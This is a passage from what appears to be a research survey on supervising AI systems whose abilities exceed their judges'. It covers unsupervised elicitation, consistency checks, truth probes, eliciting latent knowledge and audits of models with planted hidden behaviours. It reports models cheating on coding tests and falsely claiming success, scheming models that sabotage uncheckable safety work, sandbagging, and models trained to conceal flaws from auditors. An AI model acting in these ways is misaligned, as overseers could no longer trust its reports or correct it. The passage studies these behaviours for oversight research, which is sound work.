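The method scores a set of labels in two ways. The first is mutual predictability. The researchers hide one label, show the model the other labelled examples and record how probable it finds the hidden one. They repeat this for every label. The total is high when all the labels follow a single idea that the model already grasps. However, labelling every statement "true" can also score well, so the second part subtracts points for contradictions, such as rating reply A above reply B and also B above A:

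$$\text{score} = \alpha \sum_i \log P(\text{label}_i \mid \text{all other labels}) - \text{contradictions}$$

where α sets the balance between the two.

The paper illustrates this with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Only one statement in each opposing pair can be true, which leaves four consistent labellings. The labelling that favours honesty and correct code scores best, because a model given an example that labels honesty as more harmless will predict the same label for correct code.

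Trying every combination of labels is impossible for a realistic dataset, so the search starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the model's most likely label and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, though less often as the search continues, which helps it escape from a bad start. Starting from eight wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately.

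Models trained on these labels did almost as well as models trained on correct ones. They scored 90.9% against 92.0% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 77.0% against 78.1% at checking solutions to mathematics problems. They scored 68.0% at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, while models trained on human labels scored 65.5%.

The most relevant test here used a task on which people do badly. The task was to tell which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. The bloggers had stated their gender, so the answer key didn't depend on anyone's judgement. Five annotators were right on about 60% of the test questions, not much better than guessing. The method reached 79.7%, and training on the true answers reached 80.5%. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels didn't bring out the model's full ability.

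This shows that a model can far exceed its human judges on a task that seems to require judgement, and that researchers can measure this if the true answers are recorded. But five annotators are a small sample, and the model evidently already had the ability.

The researchers also designed a task to make the method fail. They imagined a user who likes poems about the sun, and built pairs of poems in which the one containing the word "sun" always counted as better. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. It did no better than chance, because its concept of a good poem was unrelated to the sun. A search for coherent labels will find a concept that is salient to the model, but the score doesn't show whether the user had that concept in mind. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests such methods on more realistic data in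 which something other than the truth is salient.

The model also did much better with its own labels than with equally accurate labels whose errors were random, possibly because its own labels were mostly wrong on questions it would have got wrong anyway. Burns and colleagues had found that a student overcame random errors more easily than errors it could reproduce, so the effect of the kind of error seems to depend on the setting.

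Finally, the researchers used the method to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched an assistant trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, though it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so this comparison depends on a judge, unlike the one with the blog posts.

Later work extends the method to values. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reports 71.3–75.4% accuracy on moral judgements, close to that of a model trained with human supervision. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses the method to answer survey questions as people from different countries would. Adding four human labels for each of the three countries or groups with the worst results, on the questions where the method was least certain,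 improved accuracy substantially, by 33% for Nigeria. The resulting labels were less coherent than the earlier, less accurate ones.

### Proofs and programs

A proof checker can verify mathematics that its users don't understand. Lean is the most widely used proof checker in the work described here. The user writes every definition and step in a formal language, and Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows. *A Domain-Specific Harness for End-to-End Automation of Optimization Research* (2026) adds a second program, which confirms what the proof establishes and which assumptions it uses.

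By late 2026, computers were checking mathematics that very few people could follow. In October, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that dozens of AI agents had written a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. The human proof fills about 15,000 pages, and the agents' work exposed errors in it, most of them minor. That month, OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), a version in the proof-checking language Lean followed a day later.

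A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended claim. In the optimisation study, a result counts as verified only after the human authors confirm that it does. The same problem arises with programs. If the requirement for a list-sorting program is written as "the output must be in ascending order", a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. For a million-line program, writing down what "safe to run" means could be as hard as reading the code.

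A weak-to-strong test with formal proofs would be simple to design. A small model would judge which of many attempted proofs are right, and a larger model would train on those judgements. Lean would check the proofs, providing the correct labels for scoring both models and training the ceiling model. The closest experiments instead use problems with a checkable final answer.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, tried to pick out the weak labels most likely to be right. They trained a small network on mathematics problems with known answers to predict, from the weak model's internal activity, whether that model's answer was correct. They then used the network to filter the weak model's answers to a harder set of problems. They tested the students on AIME, a difficult school competition, where the weak model, with 1.7 billion parameters, solved only 4.3% of the problems.

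| Student's training | 4-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 18.9% |
| Unfiltered weak answers | 19.6% | 26.0% |
| Filtered weak answers | 22.0% | 26.6% |
| Correct answers | 22.9% | 27.4% |

Students trained on filtered answers got over 90% of the improvement that correct answers would have given them. Unfiltered answers gave 73% and 84% of that improvement, so much of the gain didn't depend on the filter. Only about 69% of the answers that passed the filter were right.

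Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure improvement from the student's own starting score. This is a stricter test than performance gap recovered (PGR), because the 8-billion-parameter student was far enough ahead of its supervisor to have a PGR of 0.63 before any training.

This experiment kept the answer key out of the student's training, but not all work described as weak-to-strong does. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, Park, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter student on mathematics, logic puzzles and code with help from a 4-billion-parameter teacher. At each step, the student gets feedback from an automatic checker on whether its answer is right. The method then compares the student's update with how the teacher's preferences changed during the teacher's own training, and strengthens the part of the update that runs in the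 same direction as that change or directly against it.

The student surpassed its teacher, and it reached the teacher's level with 33–67% fewer updates than it needed when trained with the checker alone. But the teacher only changes how fast the student learns from the checker's verdicts. Without a checker, the student would have no verdicts to learn from, so we can infer little from the method's success about learning from weak labels alone.

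### Forecasts

Nobody knows the answer to a forecasting question when a model makes its prediction, so the answer can't have leaked into the training data, but everyone can find it out later. In a weak-to-strong test, a small model would forecast thousands of events, and researchers would train a larger model on its probabilities. They would train a ceiling model on the outcomes of past events, then score all three models on events that hadn't happened when the models made their forecasts.

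A single outcome is a noisy measure of a forecast's quality, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains. A model that gives a one-in-six chance of rolling a six on a fair die is exactly right. But if a six comes up, its Brier score (the squared difference between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) is 0.69, while a model that gave a 90% chance gets 0.01. The correct model scores better only over many rolls, with an average of 0.14 against 0.68.

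*Future-as-Label* (2026) comes closest to providing what a weak-to-strong forecasting experiment needs. It trained a model on events whose outcomes were known, then tested it on 293 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and 500 questions that the researchers generated about later events. This training improved forecasts more than asking the untrained model several times and taking the median. Because the trained model learned from real outcomes, it can serve as a ceiling for a student that learns from a weaker forecaster, but the study did not train such a student. The Metaculus set is also rather small for comparing students, since an accuracy of 75% on 293 questions has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points.

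The bigger limitation is how long some questions take to resolve. Questions that resolve within weeks are good for research, but people have to decide whether to use an AI system before they can score a forecast of whether it will cause serious harm over ten years.

### Research completed after training ends

New research results have the same advantage as forecasts if they appear after a model's training data ends. Predicting them is also closer to what developers might want from an AI researcher. The weak supervisor could be a group of experts who predict how experiments will turn out. A student model would train on their predictions and then be graded against the published results.

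Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, had most of what such a test needs. They collected pairs of research ideas, such as two ways of getting around a model's safety training, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 past results to predict which idea would do better on a set of benchmarks. They also gave the model a tool that searched older papers. At least one idea in each of the 1,585 test pairs was newer than the model's training data.

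The fine-tuned system was right 77% of the time, whereas GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning was close to chance. On a harder set of 45 pairs about language models, the system scored 64.4% and the majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%. The system's lead is only seven pairs, 29 correct against 22, so its size is uncertain. The system also scored 63.6% on a set of unpublished projects, whose results it could not have seen.

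Papers tend to report that their new method did better, so a model might succeed by always choosing the newer idea. The researchers checked for this and found that accuracy didn't depend much on which idea was newer.

The study did not include a student trained on the experts' predictions. I expect such a student would do poorly, because the experts' labels were no better than guesses and the model showed little ability until it had trained on true results. In the blog-post task, by contrast, the model already had the knowledge and training only needed to draw it out. A method that works for one kind of task could therefore fail on the other.

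Laboratory experiments provide a similar test outside computing. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to rank chemicals, materials or proteins by a result already measured in a laboratory. 100 tasks came from recent papers and 16 from unpublished experiments. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one averages 0.

The best of 13 agent configurations, which used some of the strongest models of autumn 2026, scored 0.478 on the tasks from papers. Giving GPT-6 Astra almost five times as long didn't raise its score. On the unpublished experiments, 12 of the 13 ranked the candidates better than chance. The agents' rankings agreed with one another (0.52) more than with the measurements (0.33), so someone without the laboratory results could easily have mistaken the agents' shared assumptions for knowledge. Tu and colleagues chose the public tasks partly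 for their difficulty, so the scores don't represent laboratory work in general.

A model's stated confidence can also fail to show which of its answers are right. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the results of experiments from after March 2025 and were right about 20% of the time, however confident they said they were. Human experts were right on about 80% of the questions they thought feasible to predict and 5% of those they didn't. A developer could use the experts' judgements of feasibility, but not the models' confidence, to decide which predictions to check.

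Citations and peer-review scores record what other researchers think of a paper, so they aren't ground truth for its quality, though they can look like it. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained models to judge papers, using citations as the measure of quality, and the models' judgement carried over to later papers, other fields and peer-review scores. But a nineteenth-century paper that assumed the aether existed would have done well on both citations and reviews.

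### From checkable tasks to honesty, intent and safety research

Proof checkers, resolved forecasts and laboratory measurements all settle clear-cut questions. Developers also want to know whether a model is honest, whether it does what its users intend and whether its safety research is sound, but these questions are mostly not clear-cut.

Honesty depends on whether a model's answer matches what it has worked out internally, so a model can be honest and mistaken, or correct while hiding its doubts. Researchers can make parts of this checkable, for example by setting an impossible coding task, so that any claim to have completed it is false. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on such tasks 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Both models were very good at programming, but this evidently hadn't made them reliably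 honest about their programs.

The ground truth about a user's intent is in the user's head. One reader of Cotra's post compared the problem to that of a business owner who needs a contract. The owner doesn't know the law, and the lawyer doesn't know what the business needs. Someone who knows both would be the equivalent of the expert in a sandwiching experiment. The reader thought people had faced this problem for centuries without solving it well.

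Some questions in safety research have clear answers, such as which of two defences stops more attacks. But before a new system is in use, no published result will settle whether a collection of such findings shows that it is safe.

One argument for expecting skill to carry over to hard-to-judge subjects is that they aren't always harder to work on. Ansh suggests that designing secure cryptography may be as difficult as alignment research, and that people can evaluate it better mainly because they have worked on it for longer. Developers could train a model with strong supervision on difficult subjects like cryptography and hope that it does equally good work on alignment. The model would then have to generalise to a new subject of similar difficulty, which Ansh expects to be easier than generalising to more difficult work. Cryptography would also provide an answer key for sandwiching experiments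 with the model that developers plan to use.

Some of the results above support this. Judgement trained on computer-science papers carried over to other fields, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues' filter worked on new sets of the same type of question.

But their filter got worse when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. Anthropic's experiments, described earlier, showed a similar drop from mathematics to code. Ansh also limits the claim. He compares the step to moving from cryptography to another part of computer science, and agrees that moving to a subject like population ethics would be harder.

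Training on checkable work might also teach the wrong lesson, because a model that always faces a checker can succeed by learning to satisfy it. On most tasks this looks the same as learning to do good work, but the two lead to different behaviour when a person replaces the checker. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training a model to win human approval leaves the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

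Researchers can test part of this by treating one checkable subject as though it were uncheckable. They might train a model on mathematics, code and forecasting, predict how well it will do at cryptography, and only then mark its work. If such predictions were accurate across many subjects, and especially across different types of task, that would be evidence that the training carries over to work no one can check. It would be weaker evidence about a scheming model, one that pursues a hidden goal. Ansh points out that such a model could probably tell the subjects apart, do good work on cryptography, where people can check it, and sabotage the safety research.

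## Consistency checks and evidence from inside the model

Even when nobody can check an answer, it may be possible to show that two answers can't both be right. Suppose a model puts Argentina's chance of winning the football World Cup at 50% and its chance of getting past the group stage at 40%. A team has to get past the group stage to win, so at least one of these numbers is wrong, whatever Argentina's real chances are.

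Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general test. It needs a relation P between questions that people can check, and a relation Q that must then hold between the true answers. A model f passes if its own answers also satisfy Q:

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \Rightarrow Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots)$$

In the football example, P is "the first event can't happen without the second", and Q is "the first probability is no higher than the second".

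Chess engines play far better than any person, so people often can't tell whether an engine's evaluation of a position is correct. But if a position has only one legal move, playing it can't affect who wins, so the evaluation should stay the same. Fluri and colleagues tested this on Leela Chess Zero, an engine whose evaluations run from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). Playing the forced move changed the evaluation by more than 0.1 in 0.4% of 400,000 positions, and by more than 0.5 in about 0.01%. In a related check, Leela's estimated chance of winning fell from 68% to 0% after the move it had recommended.

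Language models did much worse at forecasting. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 1, but GPT-3.5's totals were off by more than 20 percentage points on 52.6% of such pairs, and GPT-4's on 10.9%. A harder check used Bayes' rule, which relates the chance of A given B to the chance of B given A. GPT-4 clearly violated it on 58.8% of the question sets.

Those models are now old, and current ones pass most of the simple checks. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) used a subtler check. Suppose a model assigns a 60% chance that a news source is careful, and assigns a claim from that source a 90% chance of being true if the source is careful and 50% if it isn't. The chance that the claim is true should then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%. If the model's answer is 85% when asked directly, its estimates are inconsistent.

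Potash asked seven models for each number separately, so that no answer could influence another. The answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were inconsistent by less than 2 percentage points on average. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger contradictions that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, so averaging repeated answers wouldn't remove them.

Whether a model contradicts itself can also depend on the form of the question. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 was consistent on 86% of propositional logic items but only 50% of items with nested negations.

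### What a contradiction proves

Consistency checks can put an upper limit on a model's accuracy, but they can't show that its accuracy is high, because wrong answers can be consistent with each other. Suppose a model answers 500 yes-or-no questions and the opposite of each, and contradicts itself on 50 of the pairs. Each contradictory pair contains exactly one wrong answer, so at least 50 of the 1,000 answers are wrong and accuracy is at most 95%. But the model could also be wrong about both questions in every other pair, which would make its accuracy 5%.

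This matters in weak-to-strong training because a student that has learned to predict its supervisor's answers can be perfectly consistent. Suppose a program leaks private data, but the supervisor is 95% sure that it doesn't. A student that copies the supervisor gives 5% to "it leaks" and 95% to "it doesn't leak", and passes the check. Another student gives 80% to "it leaks" and 40% to "it doesn't leak", and fails. The second student is far more accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.10 against the first student's 0.90 (lower is better).

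Real supervisors contradict themselves, so consistency checks would probably catch some students that copy them. But people can also hold consistent false beliefs, and a student trained to be consistent might learn a version of its supervisor's views with the contradictions removed.

Adding more consistency checks doesn't solve this problem. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes testing models with a theorem by Bruno de Finetti. The theorem says that a set of probabilities obeys the laws of probability exactly when no combination of bets priced at those probabilities guarantees a loss. Suppose a forecaster gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning, and one of them must win. If the forecaster pays 60 cents per candidate for a bet that returns $1 if that candidate wins, the forecaster spends $1.20 to receive $1.

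A computer can check probabilistic consistency from the model's answers alone. If the answers pass, no further test of this kind can find a fault in them, so only another kind of evidence can show whether they are accurate. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) gives an extreme example. For questions with three possible labels, a system could give every label a probability of 1/3 and every "not this label" a probability of 2/3. It would satisfy every identity the study tests while providing no information about any question.

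Contradictions can still be a useful warning sign. Within each of the seven models Potash tested, larger contradictions went with larger errors (correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Part of this relationship is automatic, since two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A developer could use contradictions to choose which answers to distrust, but Potash could establish the correlation only because the test questions had known probabilities.

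Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, found a similar relationship across forecasters. On one set of questions, consistency about conditional probabilities had a 0.92 correlation with accuracy. But on another set, forecasters that were more consistent about events and their opposites tended to be slightly less accurate. They also point out that more capable models tend to be both more consistent and better at forecasting, which would produce some correlation even if one didn't cause the other.

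### When consistency becomes the target

Consistency can stop being a good sign of accuracy once developers optimise for it. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions on particular checks. The forecasts became more consistent on those checks, but they didn't reliably become more consistent on others or more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had found a similar problem when they told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Large violations of the opposites check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

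*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of reconciling forecasts from GPT-5.1. The violations in this table are cases where the probabilities of all possible outcomes don't add up to 1.

| Method | Change in violations | Change in Brier score (negative is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Move the forecasts to the nearest consistent set | −100% | −2.8% |
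| Use a language model without further training | −100% | +4.0% |
| Average ten separate forecasts | −42% | −6.6% |
| Use a model trained for consistency and accuracy | −86% | −9.3% |

Two methods removed every consistency violation, but one barely improved accuracy and the other reduced it. The most accurate method left some violations. It trained a smaller model to reconcile related forecasts by reading GPT-5.1's reasoning about each. That training used the real outcomes of past events as well as consistency, so it needed ground truth.

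Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can also reinforce its mistakes. Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time and B 40%. Rewarding the majority answer pushes A towards 100%. Accuracy on that question then rises from 60% towards 100% if A is correct, but falls from 40% towards 0% if B is correct. The reward rises by the same amount either way. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of training drives the model's most common answer towards certainty even when it is wrong.

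In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested majority-vote rewards on small Qwen and Llama models. Only models with extra mathematical pretraining made lasting progress. One general-purpose model improved at science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 training steps as its answers converged on a single output, which maximises agreement.

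One explanation, from *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), is that training favours changes that make the same answer more likely on every question, because they are rewarded on all the questions at once. Learning something about a single question is rewarded only on that question. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) finds that other rewards based on a model's own confidence also fail eventually, in different ways. For example, rewarding the probability of the whole reply encourages very short replies, because each extra word usually lowers that probability.

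### Looking for truth in a model's activations

Researchers can also examine the calculations that produce an answer. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot \phi(x) + b)$$

Here φ(x) is the list of activations for a statement x, θ is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ converts the total into a probability. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and statements further along that direction get higher probabilities. Researchers usually find the weights by training the probe on statements they have labelled true or false, but they have no such labels for questions that nobody can answer.

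Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which needs no labels to find a direction. (Collin Burns later led OpenAI's work on weak-to-strong generalisation.) CCS turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It adjusts the activations to remove the average difference between statements ending in "Yes" and those ending in "No". It then searches for a probe that minimises

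$$\left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

where p⁺ is the probability that the "Yes" statement is true and p⁻ the probability that the "No" statement is true. The first term is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own it would accept a probe that always answers 50%, so the second term rewards confidence. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

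Across five language models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained on correct labels reached 83.7%. When the researchers tried to mislead the model UnifiedQA with examples of wrong answers, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 80%. This is evidence that a model's activations can contain correct information that doesn't appear in its answers.

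However, the method doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In these tests, the researchers chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy, which required knowing the correct answers. They suggest that logical relations between statements could identify the "true" end without labels.

A more serious problem is that the direction may have nothing to do with truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can minimise the CCS loss. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 for every question that mentions an animal, and do the reverse for all other questions. Its probabilities would be perfectly consistent and confident, but they would not show which answers are true.

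The proof shows that such probes can exist, not that CCS will find them. In one experiment, though, Farquhar and colleagues added the opinion of a fictional character called Alice to film reviews, choosing at random whether she thought each review was positive or negative. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's real sentiment. Methods without the consistency term did the same, which suggests that they all found whatever was most salient in the activations.

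Burns argued that few features of a model would behave like truth, so people might be able to list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of those sets of beliefs could be largely consistent.

### The human simulator problem

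The hardest false direction to rule out would be one that tracks what people believe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that predicts what security cameras filming a diamond will show. If a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing picture, the system may need to represent the theft internally to predict the footage, but a person watching the footage would think the diamond was still there.

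Developers could train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions from the system's internal state, using cases where people know what happened. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes two reporters that could emerge. A direct translator turns the system's representation of the world into terms that people understand. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage. The two give the same answers whenever people are right, so training on those cases can't distinguish them. Their answers differ in the cases that matter most, when the footage has fooled everyone.

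One reply is to stage some thefts in which the footage still looks normal. Developers would know that the diamond had gone, and could penalise the reporter for answering that it was still there. This rules out simulating someone who has seen only the footage, but the reporter could learn to simulate someone who also knows about the staged thefts. Such a reporter would still fail on a kind of tampering that no developer understood. Even so, staging thefts is probably the most practical reply, because developers can hold back some staged cases to test the reporter.

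Another approach is to favour reporters that need little computation. The AI system has already worked out what happened, so translating its conclusion might take less computation than reproducing a person's reasoning. But if the system represents the world very differently from people, the translation could take more.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a third proposal, which rewards reporters for giving more varied answers. Many situations can produce the same footage. A human simulator would give the same answer for all of them, while a direct translator would distinguish between them. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses the system's internal state as if it were a random number to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would vary, but they wouldn't describe what had happened.

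These counterexamples show that training under the proposals could produce a human simulator instead of a direct translator, but not that it usually would. The outcome probably depends on whether what happened is more salient to the model than what people would think had happened. CCS's success with misleading prompts gives some reason for optimism, but its failure with Alice's opinions is reason for some caution.

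### Testing the tools on planted behaviours

Researchers can measure how well these tools work by planting a behaviour in a model and asking someone else to find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such test among recent studies in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or cheating on programming tests, and trained them not to admit to it.

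An AI agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses. The researchers counted an investigation as successful if any guess described the planted behaviour. The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% of the time with the best tool. That tool used another AI model to write many pieces of text for the target model to continue outside the usual chat format. It didn't use activations.

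Internal tools, which examine or change activations, helped in some cases. The agent discovered one model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts through conversation alone, and in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. However, on models with the stronger training against confessing, internal tools reduced the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average. A method that pushed activations in a direction associated with honesty also did badly, with an overall success rate of 22.3%. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then wasted time investigating.

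Success rates depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The average across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group, which had learned its behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which group better resembles a future model with a flaw that developers didn't plant.

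These percentages are also a poor guide to false alarms, because the agent was told to find a planted behaviour, every model had one, and nine wrong guesses didn't count against it. Developers investigating a new model wouldn't know whether there was anything to find. Even without false alarms, a clean result would be only limited reassurance. If a model had a 10% chance of a hidden flaw beforehand, failing to find one with a tool that detects 58% of flaws would reduce that chance only to about 4.5%.

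A more recent method did better on a smaller test. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) first checked whether 13 AuditBench models clearly showed the behaviours they were supposed to have. Only seven did, and the new method, which uses fine-tuning to bring out hidden behaviours, worked on all seven. But a method that works 65% of the time would get a perfect score on a seven-model test about once in 20 tries. The six exclusions also show that researchers need to verify the answer key even when they planted the behaviours themselves.

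Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave clear traces in its activations. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses similar tests and warns that a tool that helps with planted behaviours may not help with natural ones.

### Models that answer questions about other models

In July 2026, the research organisation Transluce published a plan to train AI models specifically for this kind of investigation. The plan, *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026), describes an assistant that would answer questions such as whether a model has a goal it wouldn't admit to. It relies on experiments, whereas CCS, which Jacob Steinhardt also worked on, searches for a single direction.

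The assistant would first turn a question into a program that runs an experiment on the model being investigated. Suppose someone asks when a model sandbags, or deliberately performs badly. Steinhardt's example program generates 20 tasks of a certain kind and gives each one to the model twice, once with a label saying the task is a safety evaluation and once without. Another AI model scores the replies from 0 to 10. If the average score is more than 1.5 points lower with the label, the program counts this as sandbagging. The assistant's job is to find kinds of task where this happens.

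Transluce plans to train the assistant on results from a large, varied collection of such programs. The assistant would first learn to predict some of a program's outputs from the others, then practise harder investigations whose results a computer can check, and finally learn to answer questions in ordinary language. Steinhardt argues that the training data can't be wrong, because running a program always gives its true output.

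People could also check the assistant's findings themselves by reading the program, running it again and inspecting the tasks and replies. Developers could measure how often the assistant correctly predicts the results of new experiments, and test it on models with planted behaviours that its training didn't include.

But a program's output can be correct without correctly answering the original question. Someone still has to decide whether a 1.5-point drop counts as sandbagging, just as someone has to check that a formal theorem matches the intended claim. The example also uses an AI judge to score the replies, so that judge's errors affect the result. On a task that no judge can assess, the scores might not show whether the model was doing its best.

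The assistant would be easiest to trust when it reports a problem, because people can rerun the experiment that revealed it. If it reports that a model never sandbags, there is no single experiment to rerun. Developers would have to rely on the assistant's record of finding such problems in other models, and on those models being similar enough to the one being tested.

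## Tests built to resemble the difficult cases

Researchers who plant a behaviour in a model know what an investigator should find. They can test training methods similarly, by taking questions whose answers they know and adding whatever they think makes the real cases hard.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, from February 2026, presents tests of this kind for unsupervised elicitation and easy-to-hard generalisation. It argues that the usual test datasets are too convenient because truth is often the most salient feature, correct and incorrect examples are equally common, and every question has an answer that the model could give. It introduces datasets that lack each of these properties.

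It used pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, which gave verdicts without step-by-step reasoning. Some methods relied on prompts. In bootstrapped prompting, for example, the model labels some examples, then labels again with those labels included in its prompt. Other methods used linear probes, including contrast-consistent search (CCS) and principal component analysis (PCA), which takes the direction along which the activations for the "yes" and "no" versions of a question differ most. An easy-to-hard probe learned from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

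As in the original CCS tests, the researchers used correct answers to decide which end of each direction meant "true".

### A feature more salient than truth

In the first test, the model had to pick the correct solution to a school mathematics problem from two options. The researchers then added a line saying that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. The professor was right only half the time, but the line lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution changed most scores by less than 5 points, and rewriting it in the past or future tense changed most by less than 2. The study's explanation is that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

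Features that occur naturally in text also skewed the methods' labels. The LIAR dataset contains statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. With a prompt about whether each statement was factually correct, nearly every method gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. With a prompt about whether comments from news sites were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave labels that matched the comments' toxicity about as well as their explicitness, or better.

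Farquhar and colleagues, whose experiment with Alice's opinions had a similar result, had expected future unsupervised methods to have the same problem.

### Rare cases and questions without an answer

Someone who wants to train a model to spot malicious programs will mostly have harmless examples. To imitate this, the study used sequences of ten computer commands that an AI agent had run. Some of these sequences downloaded and ran dummy malware. The study measured how often a method ranked a randomly chosen safe sequence as safer than a randomly chosen malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5.

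When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75, reaching 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model. It trained only on the statements about numbers, so the mix of safe and malicious commands couldn't affect it. On the 8-billion-parameter model it scored 0.67, although CCS reached 0.75 on that model with balanced training data.

Even 0.87 would be weak protection against rare attacks. If one sequence in 100 is malicious, on average about 13 of the 99 safe ones will look more suspicious than it does.

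Scores on the commands were already low with balanced data. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the same study, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute the low scores to salient features such as length. The safe and malicious sequences were about equally long, so sorting them by length wouldn't separate them.

Unbalanced data didn't always hurt. On the mathematics problems, CCS and PCA did about as well as with balanced data, or better, when every training solution was wrong, but significantly worse when every solution was right. The researchers were surprised that the methods did well with only wrong solutions. Both methods subtract the average activation of all the "yes" statements, which are all false when every solution is wrong, so the subtraction should have removed much of the information about truth.

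The third test mixed mathematics with opinions on political questions, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to wrong ones and middling scores to opinions. The researchers measured how much of the total variation in scores came from the mathematics. This share approaches 100% when the opinions all get middling scores and is 50% when opinion scores vary as much as mathematics scores. The share was below 60% for every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method, including some that were good at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

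Some methods learned to tell mathematics from politics instead of learning which answers were true. Bootstrapped prompting marked all the liberal answers as correct. A probe did well when trained on correct labels, with opinions marked as halfway between true and false, so the model's activations contained the information the other methods missed. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this mixture of questions is unrealistic, because the two kinds look so different that a method can sort them by source.

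### Two partial remedies

One remedy trains a single probe on both the CCS objective and the labelled statements about numbers. These easy labels might stop CCS from finding irrelevant concepts. The other remedy, ensembling, adds up the scores of 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that at least one detects truth. Some ensembles reversed any probe that disagreed with the rest on more than half of the examples. Others gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy task.

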